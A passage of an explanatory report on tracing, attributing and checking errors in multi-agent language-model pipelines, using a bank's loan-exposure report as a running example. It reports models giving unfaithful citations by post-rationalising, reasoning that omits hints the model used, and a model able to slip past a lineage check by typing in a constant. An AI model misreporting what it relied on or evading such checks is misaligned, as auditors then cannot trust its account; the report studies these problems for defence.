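The link can be exact for numbers. Agent 4 can write a reference to agent 3's result, and ordinary code can replace the reference with 25.5%. The figure then has true where-provenance, because a program copied it from a known location. The fact registry in Gibert and colleagues' banking pipeline could support this arrangement. But copying the number this way does not control the words around it, so agent 4 could still describe a correctly inserted 25.5% as "comfortable".

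For other claims, a person or program has to choose the link, and often it is the model that wrote the text. Early systems did this badly. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Newer models are generally better at this, but the wrong citations in the accounting test by Tumpati and colleagues suggest that the problem remains.

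### Supporting a claim and being its source

An agent may cite a document that supports its claim but have taken the claim from somewhere else. Suppose agent 1 takes the third loan's amount from an email in its input and then cites the contract, which gives the same €50m. Anyone who checks the citation will find it correct. Next month, the email has a typing error and the agent reports €5m, again citing the contract. The person investigating will look for the cause in the contract instead of the email.

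Researchers call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the model relied on the document to make the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2025) reports that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. It attributes this to post-rationalisation, in which the model produces a statement from what it learned in training and then finds a document that fits. The figure is an upper value from one experiment and shouldn't be taken as a general rate.

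Asking the model to explain its output does not solve the problem, because the explanation is another output of the same model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. These models are now old, and a hint in a test question differs from a loan contract, but the result shows that a model can use a piece of text without mentioning it in its explanation.

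How much this matters depends on how the bank will use the citation. To check whether €50m is right, the bank only needs a correct citation, because it can compare the figure with the contract whether or not the agent read it. To find the cause of an error, or every figure that a bad source has affected, the bank needs to know what the agent relied on. A citation written by the model is weak evidence of that, so the bank should record it as model-generated and keep it separate from the dependencies that software has observed.

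### Letting the model write the query

The bank can avoid much of this uncertainty if the model writes a query or a program and ordinary software runs it. Agent 2 might write a query that multiplies each loan by the rate for its currency and adds the results for each parent company. The database can then compute the lineage from the query, as Presto does for the revenue example. Only the query processes the data, so the lineage doesn't depend on what influenced the model when it wrote the query.

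The query can still be wrong. But if agent 2 omits the conversion, the computed lineage of the total will contain no exchange-rate column. The bank could have a program reject any total of loans in several currencies whose lineage lacks that column. A correct query can also be reused every month, so the agent has fewer chances to make a new mistake.

A model can defeat this check by typing the rate, 1.15, into the query instead of looking it up in the rates table. The answer would be correct in April, but the rate would have no source and would stay the same in May. The same program could look for typed-in constants, although some, such as the 25% limit, may be legitimate.

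Computed lineage can also vary when nothing important has changed. Cheney and colleagues show two queries that always give the same result, but one takes a company's name from a table of agencies and the other from a table of tours, so the where-provenance differs. If an agent writes a new query each month, the lineage may change only because the query did. Someone would have to review the difference, which is another reason to keep a query that works.

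Queries also need data already in tables. Agent 1 has to read contracts and agent 4 has to write prose, so both ends of the bank's pipeline still depend on a model. For agent 1, the practical record is a link from each extracted value to the exact passage in the contract. A person can check that link in seconds, though it doesn't prove what the model relied on.

### Rerunning only what depends on a change

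Lineage can also control which steps run. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose "execution lineage", in which every step declares its inputs in advance and receives nothing else from earlier steps. The software gives each step v an identity

k(v) = h(specification of v, inputs of v, identities of the steps directly before v)

where h is a hash function, which turns its inputs into a short fingerprint. If the fingerprint has not changed, the software reuses the stored output. If it has, the step runs again. When the bank corrects the exchange rate, agents 2, 3 and 4 get new fingerprints and run again, while agent 1's extracted loans stay as they are.

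Rosen and Rosen tested this with GPT-5.2 on a policy memo about expanding telehealth. In the first task, the update concerned staff recruitment, which the memo did not depend on, so the right response was to leave the memo alone. They compared execution lineage with two simpler methods that gave the model the old memo and the current sources and asked it to update the memo. They ran each method three times.

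| Method | Memo left unchanged | Runs that imported unrelated material | Input tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 11,655 | 33.5 s |
| Ordinary update, told what had changed | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 11,694 | 55.0 s |
| Execution lineage | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 382 | 7.9 s |

The second task changed the criteria behind the recommendation, adding that the expansion must not increase the budget in its first year. All three methods put the new condition in the final memo. But the ordinary updates scored only 0.50 for consistency between the memo and the documents it was based on, compared with 1.00 for execution lineage. Execution lineage was slower this time, at 73.6 seconds against 31.1 and 38.7 for the others, because it also had to update the intermediate documents.

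The perfect scores are weak evidence for execution lineage. It received the map of dependencies and the other methods did not, so it should leave the memo unchanged by design. The test also covered only three runs of two tasks in one scenario, and Rosen and Rosen work for ThruWire, a company in this field. The more informative result is that the ordinary method rewrote the memo every time, even when it was told that only the recruitment material had changed. A bank that asks an agent to "update" last month's report could therefore see changes in paragraphs whose data has not changed.

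Execution lineage does not show what happened inside a step. If one row of the ownership table changes, the software reruns all of agent 2's work, and the model may introduce errors into rows that were correct. Dividing the work into smaller steps reduces this risk. The fingerprint also has to include the exact model version, or the software may reuse results from a model that the bank has since replaced.

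Reusing stored results preserves mistakes as well as correct work. If agent 2 skips the conversion once and its inputs stay the same, the software will return the stored €100m every time someone requests the April report. An auditor will get 24.0% on each attempt, along with a complete record of the steps that produced it.

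## Can the record show which agent made the mistake?

An auditor who doubts the 24.0% has three separate jobs, and a complete record of the run helps with each in a different way.

| Task | Method | Result in the bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing back | Follow the links from the figure to its sources | Agent 3's division and addition, agent 2's table, the three contracts and the capital figure |
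| Finding the fault | Compare what each step received with what it produced | Agent 2 received £100m and wrote €100m |
| Tracing forward | Follow the links from the wrong value to everything that used it | The group total, the 24.0%, the words "within the limit" and a return to the supervisor that shows no breach |

The error first becomes visible in agent 3's group total, because that is the first figure someone might compare with another, such as the €255m in the ledger. But agent 3 added correctly. Tracing the total back leads to agents 1 and 2 and all three contracts, without showing which of them is wrong.

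In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) tested how much the links alone help a model name the faulty step in four sets of failed runs. Telling the model which steps had used which earlier outputs changed its accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 percentage points. When the model was also given the results of checks on how agents had used those outputs, its accuracy rose by another 2.4 to 3.4 points. In one example, a program correctly reports that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy. The links would look the same if the agent had read the result correctly.

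Tracing forward from this loan can also miss errors. If agent 2 skipped the conversion for every sterling loan that month, the totals for other corporate groups are wrong too, but the trace won't reach them because they don't depend on this loan. The bank has to know the cause before it can find all the incorrect totals.

### Which mistake counts?

Most research on finding faults uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* An error is decisive if correcting it, with all earlier steps unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, τ is the original run and τ(t) is the run after correcting step t, the decisive step is

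t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0 }

In the bank example, correcting agent 2's conversion gives 25.5%, so the conversion is the decisive step. The first mistake in a run isn't always decisive. If agent 1 had misspelled a borrower's name and agent 2 had still found the right parent, correcting the spelling wouldn't have changed the result.

Sometimes no single step is decisive, and better records would not help to single out one agent. For example, three agents might each read one contract and round the loan to the nearest million, so that €90.4m, €114.4m and €45.4m become 90, 114 and 45. The reported total is €249m, but the true total is €250.2m, which is over the limit. Restoring the decimals for one loan gives €249.4m, and for two loans €249.8m, so the breach appears only if all three agents stop rounding. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this diffuse causation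 and concludes that only the agents as a group can bear responsibility for it.

When two agents both make serious mistakes, correcting only one may also not change the conclusion. If agent 1 misses the third contract and agent 2 skips the conversion, the total is €190m. Correcting only agent 1 gives €240m and correcting only agent 2 gives €205m, both under the limit, so the breach stays hidden. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their full wording by assuming that the steps after the correction are also done properly. Agent 1 then gets all the blame, even though agent 2's mistake alone would have hidden the breach.

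A later agent may also have had a duty to catch the error. If agent 3's instructions told it to compare the total with the ledger and it didn't, making that comparison would also have saved the report, but the earliest-step rule names only agent 2. *AUDITA* (2026) argues that naming a single culprit leaves out a joint cause in nearly every case of this kind. Fixing the missed comparison may be more useful to the bank, since that check would catch other errors too. If agent 3 had no such instruction, it did its job, so the verdict depends on what each agent's instructions said at the time.

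Barrak used a simpler rule in the three-stage chains. It assigns blame to the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage repaired. Applying the rule requires knowing the right answer for every stage. It can also be unfair, because if the planner gives one wrong answer and the executor works out a different wrong answer, only the planner gets the blame.

### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could find decisive errors. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. In 126 runs, a program assembled a team of agents for the question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

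Three experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took 84 hours, or almost half an hour per run. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements, and they discussed those until they agreed.

GPT-4o then used three methods. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases on average. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, it found the right step in 14.2% of cases. Neither method was best at both tasks. In the short runs, reading everything at once was worse at finding the step than random guessing, which is right 19% of the time.

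Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because there are few agents to choose from, an average of 3.6 in the short runs and 5.7 in the long ones. A model can also name the right agent for the wrong reason. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the long runs but the right step in only 6.9%.

Newer methods work out which steps depend on one another, then look for the point where correct information became wrong. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, another agent compared the lists but left out the film in tenth place and used the eleventh instead. Step 19 gave the answer as five films instead of six. The method traced the path from 12 to 16 to 19 and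 identified step 16 as the mistake, as the experts had. Agent 2's mistake is similar because it also had the correct information and used it wrongly.

In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace backwards from the visible failure, then forwards to mark where each error began, passed through or disappeared. They also look for loops in which agents repeat an action without progress. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) use handoffs and repeated numbers or phrases to select the steps that a model should read closely.

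| Study | Date | Model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | May 2025 | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | October 2026 | GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | October 2026 | Jev | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | October 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |

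The figures for Liao and colleagues and for Guo and colleagues combine their separate results for the short and long runs. The rows aren't fully comparable. For example, Luo and colleagues told the model the right answer to each question, while Liao and colleagues and Guo and colleagues did not.

Better methods explain much of the improvement, since Liao and colleagues still used GPT-4o. Luo and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the right step in 28.3% of runs when it read the whole log, and in 46.2% with their method. But researchers have had the same 184 runs since 2025, so some of the gain may come from learning how these particular experts assign blame. Liao and colleagues' method, for example, includes rules for choosing between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out.

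Accuracy is much lower on long logs. Luo and colleagues also used LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. At best, they identified the exact step where the mistake occurred in 23.6% of runs, and came within five steps of it in 36.2%. The bank's four-agent chain is short, but an agent that reads hundreds of contracts one by one would leave a log of this length.

### Planted errors leave clues

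Scores are far higher on Who&When Pro, a larger successor. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators produced its 12,326 failed runs by planting errors in successful runs and keeping only those that failed as a result, so the decisive step is known for certain without expert judgement. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the right step 80.3% of the time.

Planting an error can leave traces unrelated to the error itself. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. A simple word-based classifier picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs, even though it looked at each step's reasoning separately. In one of the systems, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped at the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on those runs scored almost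 perfectly, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

Guo and colleagues found a similar leak in the Magentic-One runs of the same benchmark. In 636 of 811 runs, the planted step was the only one that didn't match the system's progress log. They removed the log before testing.

On another benchmark, a classifier that saw only the words of the current step found 65.7% of planted errors but 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The planted and natural errors came from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a bank shouldn't choose a fault-finding tool by its score on planted errors alone.

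### How far experts agree

Natural failures don't contain these clues, but someone has to decide which agent was at fault. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts labelled failures independently, then settled the uncertain cases by discussion. Before discussion, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead keeps the differing opinions, on the grounds that a failure can have several reasonable explanations. If so, a tool that disagrees with a benchmark's label isn't always wrong.

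Experts can also classify what went wrong without identifying which agent caused it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applied a scheme of 14 failure types, called MAST, to more than 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent systems. According to Meiklejohn's summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026), the systems failed between 41% and 87% of the time, and a language model that applied the scheme matched human experts with 94% accuracy.

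| Category | Share of failures | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32.4% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%) |

The verification category consists of runs that stopped too early (6.2%) and missing, incomplete or incorrect checks (17.3%). The second share could be higher in a bank's monthly pipeline, where ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and agents have little chance to repeat a step or miss the signal to stop. But a poor check usually lets through a mistake that another agent has already made, so these failures may well have two causes.

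### Subtracting inherited damage

Yu and colleagues tried to find a faulty agent by disabling one agent, comparing that run with a normal run on the same question, and scoring how much each agent's output had deteriorated. The agent whose output changed most is not necessarily the faulty one, because the output of an agent that depends on bad input may deteriorate as much as that of the agent that caused the problem.

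Their method, based on the REPA model of error propagation, therefore subtracts the deterioration that an agent would be expected to inherit:

r(v) = max(0, Δh(v) − Σ w(u,v) Δh(u))

Δh(v) is the deterioration in agent v's output, and the sum covers the agents u that feed into v. The weight w(u,v) is the share of u's deterioration that normally carries over to v. The agent with the largest remainder is the suspect.

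For example, suppose agent 1's output doesn't change, agent 2's deteriorates by 0.6, and agent 3's deteriorates by 0.7. If 90% of agent 2's deterioration normally carries over to agent 3, that accounts for 0.54 of agent 3's deterioration and leaves 0.16. All of agent 2's 0.6 remains, because agent 1's output didn't change. The largest remainder therefore points to agent 2, even though agent 3's output deteriorated most.

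In the test, the method identified the disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the largest change. False positives fell from 23% to 5%.

Yu and colleagues call this finding exploratory, and the fault was unusually easy to recognise because the disabled agent returned a placeholder message that no answer was available. The scoring measured only whether each agent had produced real content for its role, so wrong but substantive content counted as normal. Agent 2's €100m would therefore show no deterioration. The method also needs a normal run for comparison. A bank could rerun April's report to get one, but the rerun might contain a different mistake.

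### A lead for the investigator

Even in the best Who&When result, about half of the steps named were wrong, so a model's verdict can guide an investigation but can't support an audit finding. It can still save time by showing investigators roughly where to look. Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the right one in 71.7% of runs. These methods can also be cheap. Guo and colleagues estimate that theirs cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 failed runs in their study.

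A tool's confidence may help sort the leads. *VERSE* (2026) reports that, in a test on planted errors, verdicts with confidence above 0.85 were right 95% of the time, but only 45% of cases reached that level. Given Xu and Gao's results, accuracy on natural errors could be lower.

Uncertain verdicts can also be useful when combined. In the Magentic-One runs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' original methods identified the agent most often responsible, even though they were frequently wrong about individual runs. A bank could use a year of such results to decide which agent to improve first.

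All these studies examined runs already known to have failed. Who&When contains no successful runs, so its scores don't show how often a tool would attribute an error to an agent when the report was correct. They also don't show whether a tool would detect that a plausible figure such as 24.0% was wrong.

For a chain as short as the bank's, an auditor may not need a model to identify which agent made the mistake. The record contains each agent's input and output, so the auditor can redo the steps in order. The figure is £100m in the contract and in agent 1's table, but €100m in agent 2's table. That comparison proves that agent 2 made the mistake, and another auditor can repeat it. For steps that require judgement, such as matching a borrower to its parent, the auditor would also need the ownership documents.

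Even then, the agent may not be to blame. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out faults in the surrounding software first, and keeping a tool's proposed explanation separate from the one a person signs. Perhaps the rates table was unavailable when agent 2 ran, and its instructions didn't cover that case. If the record doesn't show whether the table was available, the auditor can report that the conversion was missing and list the evidence needed to explain why.

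## Which checks catch errors, and where in the chain should they be placed?

If someone had compared agent 2's table with the contracts before agent 3 started work, the 24.0% would not have reached the board. A check after agent 4 might catch the mistake, but by then the text contains no loan amounts to compare.

Singh and Pawar tested how much the timing of checks matters. They ran their pipeline of Researcher, Analyst, Writer and Reviewer agents without checks, then with a number-matching program after the last agent, then with the same program at every handoff.

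| | No check | End check | Handoff checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |

### Why the end check made almost no difference

Singh and Pawar's end check left only eight fewer errors than no check at all, out of 346. That difference is probably just variation between two runs, since the check could only flag wrong numbers in the finished report, and no agent ran afterwards to act on the flags.

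The experiment therefore changed both when the check ran and whether anyone could act on it. In Singh and Pawar's first experiment, a similar number-matching program found 67.1% of the planted errors in the final text. A bank that held every flagged report until it was corrected would stop many of those errors, so 58.4% is not a fair estimate of what an end check can achieve.

Handoff checks still have advantages. Early in the chain, a figure has one source and is easy to compare against it. Early correction also leaves less work to redo. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that an average of 1.0 round of contaminated work had built up before a correction at step 2, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

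The 16.2% also depends on the checks having reference values to compare with the agents' figures. With those values, only one of the checks' 266 interventions was a false alarm. A bank has reference values for loan amounts in its contracts and ledger, but not for a ratio it has never calculated before. The checks also allowed differences of up to 2%, which is just enough to hide the breach in the bank example.

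Errors often remained even after a check correctly flagged them. The check at the first handoff flagged 75.4% of the planted errors, yet 70.2% were still in the Analyst's output, compared with 92.2% without checks. In 87 of the 266 flagged cases, the agents dropped the wrong number without replacing it with the right one. Singh and Pawar suggest inserting the correct value into the next agent's input instead of attaching a note about it.

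They also conclude that the first check is more useful than the other two combined, because all three flagged only 1.5 points more errors than the first did. This comparison counts the errors flagged, not the errors removed. After the Writer finished, 24.6% of the errors remained, compared with 65.9% without checks, so the second check may have removed many errors that the Analyst had kept despite the first flag. Singh and Pawar did not run the pipeline with only the first check, which would have settled this.

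### Stopping false claims between agents

Xie and colleagues built a layer between the agents that can block messages as well as flag them. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a graph of claims it has already confirmed and their sources. Claims that follow from confirmed ones go through. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the layer returns the message to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence, to be rewritten. Claims that are neither confirmed nor contradicted go through with a label or go to a verification step first, depending on the mode.

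| Mode | Results free of the false claim | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check their own work | 32% | 101 s | 13,212 |
| Layer labels unconfirmed claims | 89% | 150 s | 20,789 |
| Layer also verifies those from influential agents | 93% | 179 s | 30,947 |
| Layer verifies all unconfirmed claims | 94% | 215 s | 56,314 |

The 32% figure is for agents that review their own output before sending it. In a separate test with no protection, only 2.2% of results were free of the false claim. When Xie and colleagues kept the detection but switched off the blocking, the share was 3.1%. This fits the failure of Singh and Pawar's end check, which could also detect errors but not stop them.

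In the bank example, the graph might already contain a confirmed claim that the second loan is £100m. Agent 2's €100m contradicts it, so the layer should return the table. If agent 1 had misread the contract, there would be no confirmed claim to contradict, and the wrong amount would pass down the chain as an unconfirmed claim.

The averages include some weak results. With one of the three agent frameworks, the strictest mode kept the false claim out of only 45% of results for one combination of task and claim. The verification step also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers built, which may have covered the false claims better than a bank's records would cover a new loan.

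### Seven kinds of check

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type and unit rules | £100m becoming €100m, which implies an exchange rate of 1.00 | A €50m loan read as €5m |
| Reconciliation with the ledger | The missing third contract | The third subsidiary listed as an independent company |
| Recomputation in ordinary code | A wrong sum or division by agent 3 | A wrong amount in agent 2's table |
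| Matching printed numbers to stored results | Agent 4 printing 25.5% as 22.5% | A stored 24.0% that is already wrong |
| A second model as reviewer | A statement that the exposure has fallen, with no data for last quarter | A plausible wrong amount, if the model can't see the contract |
| Voting among several runs | A conversion that agent 2 skips in one run out of 20 | A conversion missing from agent 2's instructions |
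| Human review | A parent company that the reviewer knows has just been sold | One wrong figure among thousands that look normal |

A unit rule has to compare a step's input with its output, because a row containing "€100m" is valid by itself. The rule also needs the original value, £100m, and the April exchange rate, 1.15.

Whether reconciliation catches an error depends heavily on the level at which the bank compares figures. Suppose the bank has lent €20bn in total. The skipped conversion makes that total €15m too low, a difference of 0.075%, which would fall within many tolerances. For the sterling loan alone, the difference is 13%. Comparing loan by loan makes the error obvious and takes very little computation.

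Recomputation catches little if it only repeats what the agent did. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 190 wrong answers by financial agents by their earliest cause. In 76% of cases, the evidence was missing or wrong, or didn't support the answer. Another 17% used the wrong definition or method, 4% mixed incompatible units, companies or measures, and 2% used the wrong period. The earliest cause was an arithmetic or sign error in only two answers (1%). A language model did the classifying and nobody checked it, so the small categories are especially uncertain.

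One agent had to assess how important a business segment was to Caterpillar, the machinery maker. It divided the segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%, when it should have divided by the revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. Rerunning the calculation would repeat the error, as it would if agent 3 divided by total capital instead of Tier 1 capital. To catch either mistake, the checker needs a formula chosen by someone other than the agent.

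Recomputation was much more useful in the bookkeeping test by Tumpati and colleagues, where the models did the additions themselves and often got them wrong. It is less useful where code already does the sums. In *MBABench-2.0*, 11% of the failures in final accuracy came from agents that had clear instructions but built the calculation wrongly.

### The right number for the wrong company

Agent 4 can also print a number that differs from the one it received. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a World Bank proposal (Solatorio, 2025), has the model attach to each number a reference to a stored claim that includes the entity, period, value and unit. The program that displays the report compares the printed number with the stored one and marks it as verified if they match. Only the display program can add this mark, so the model can't forge it by writing "verified".

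The bank decides whether a match requires equality, permits rounding, or allows an approximate figure if the text says "about". Rounding can hide a breach when a figure is close to a limit. An exposure of €250.4m is 25.04% of Tier 1 capital and breaches the rule, but the report could show it as 25.0% and still receive the mark.

Solatorio states that the mark does not show that the data or the reasoning is right. In the faulty run, agent 3 stored 24.0%, so a printed 24.0% would be marked "verified". Numbers without a reference get no mark, and neither do statements such as "within the limit".

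Simpler tools only check whether the printed number appears somewhere in the source. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this misses by giving three current models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 540 questions about company filings. Between 95% and 99% of the numerical claims matched the source in digits and arithmetic. Of the claims that failed at least one check, 68% to 82% matched the source in digits and arithmetic but were wrong about what the number referred to, such as the company, the period or the unit.

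For example, one question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 investment group held. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number was in the filings, but it was the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

Group totals were the hardest questions for all three models. About 91% of the claims passed the check on digits and arithmetic, but fewer than half referred to the right thing. Half of the mistaken claims that passed the number check gave one member's holding as the group's. The bank would make the same mistake if it reported the first subsidiary's €90m as its exposure to the whole group. Only nine groups were suitable for these questions, so the exact rates are uncertain. Some of the errors also occurred because the search step often failed to retrieve every document a question needed.

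### A second model as reviewer

A reviewing model can check prose, which a unit rule can't. It might detect that agent 4 has no data for last quarter or has left out the exchange-rate warning. It is less reliable at judging whether a financial answer is right. Guan and colleagues gave a model reviewer 357 answers, of which 190 were wrong, and compared its verdicts with those of a system that used a model to organise the evidence and fixed rules to decide the verdict.

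| | Wrong answers accepted (of 190) | Correct answers rejected (of 167) |
|---|---|---|
| Model reviewer | 120 | 12 |
| Rule-based checks | 21 | 65 |

The rules also returned no decision on 67 answers. The comparison favours the rules because they had access to the filing tables and the reviewer did not. Guan and colleagues also developed their error categories from the same 190 answers.

The model reviewer can also be too strict. In another test, which used subtotals from company accounts, it rejected 247 correct answers. The rules rejected 17 correct answers and 94 of the 96 wrong ones, and accepted one wrong answer. They checked answers against the official figures and the formulas connecting them, which are comparable to a bank's own ledger. When that kind of evidence is available, ordinary rules are a much better choice than a model reviewer.

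### Voting, and a million steps without a mistake

Running an agent several times and taking the majority answer removes most random slips. If agent 2 randomly skips the conversion in 5% of runs, at least two of three runs will skip it only 0.7% of the time. But if its instructions never mention conversion, all three runs may well agree on €100m.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player moves the discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini for each move and made them all correctly.

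For each move, it kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right one first gets k votes ahead is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each move has a 99.9% chance of being right, a million moves without voting would almost certainly include a mistake. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes raises the chance of getting every move right to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes.

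This works only if separate attempts seldom go wrong on the same step. In the puzzle they rarely did. When Meyerson and colleagues had the model try 10,000 moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times. They also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these tended to come from runs where the model was confused. When they repaired the format instead, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves. A reporting pipeline that automatically repairs broken files may therefore keep some of its least reliable output.

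The puzzle also had features that a risk report lacks. Each move had one right answer, and the prompt contained the strategy and the exact position of every disc. The program could count votes by checking whether answers were identical, but two good paragraphs about the bank's lending will almost never be identical. No prompt contains a rule that settles every question of ownership, either. Meyerson and colleagues say their method covers carrying out a known plan and would need extending to tasks where the model has to devise one.

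Parts of agent 1's work do resemble the puzzle. "What currency is this loan in?" has one short answer, so voting could help answer it. Converting the currency resembles the puzzle even more, but a line of ordinary code can do that without a vote.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Using different models does less to prevent repeated mistakes than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors.

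Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. In general, if m is the share that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | Assumed, for independent reviewers |
| 0.07 | 1.6% | Leading models paired with small open ones |
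| 0.39 | 4.5% | Nine models from seven families |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 |

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the 0.07 and the 0.56 by having models choose the better of two responses. The three leading models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent reviewers would. At that correlation, a second reviewer catches only 40% of what the first one misses, instead of the 90% it would catch if their errors were independent.

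A weaker model can therefore be a useful second reviewer. If it misses 34% of errors but its misses have a correlation of only 0.07 with the first reviewer's, about 4.4% of errors get past both, compared with 6.0% for two strong reviewers. The weaker model would probably also raise more false alarms.

Choosing another company's model may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as Gemini models were with one another (0.40). *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product descriptions in online shops, did find a higher correlation within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34).

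These correlations come from tasks unlike a bank report, but Singh and Pawar's data on planted financial errors gives similar results. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84 of the 346 errors and Qwen3.5 missed 45. Both models missed 25 of the same errors, compared with about 11 if their misses were independent. Across all six pairs of models, the correlation between misses was between 0.28 and 0.42. None of these models could see the filings, which may explain part of the correlation.

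Adding more judges to a panel soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the 0.39 in the table and calculated that nine models provide about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right.

Voting can even lower accuracy if weaker models that share a mistake outvote the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

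In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the majority often chose that option.

A check that uses different evidence is more independent than one that uses a different model, because language models tend to misread contracts in similar ways. Checking against the ledger, or with a line of code that multiplies by 1.15, isn't prone to those misreadings.

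### Errors that are already in the source

All these checks can pass when the source record is wrong. If a clerk typed €50m instead of €500m into the third contract and that figure was copied into the ledger, the extraction, reconciliation and recomputation will all be consistent with €50m. Yu and colleagues' results on shared errors suggest that adding more agents would not help either.

The bank can find such an error only with evidence from outside the pipeline. It could ask the borrower to confirm the balance, compare the loan with the cash that left the bank, or look up the parent company in a public register. These checks are slow, so it makes sense to do them when a loan enters the bank's records rather than every time an agent writes a report.

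### What people catch

A person can do all of that, and may also know things that no record contains. At Citigroup, an employee reportedly noticed the $35bn understatement in the British unit. But none of the experiments above measured how many mistakes people find when they read a fluent, mostly correct report, as a risk committee does every month.

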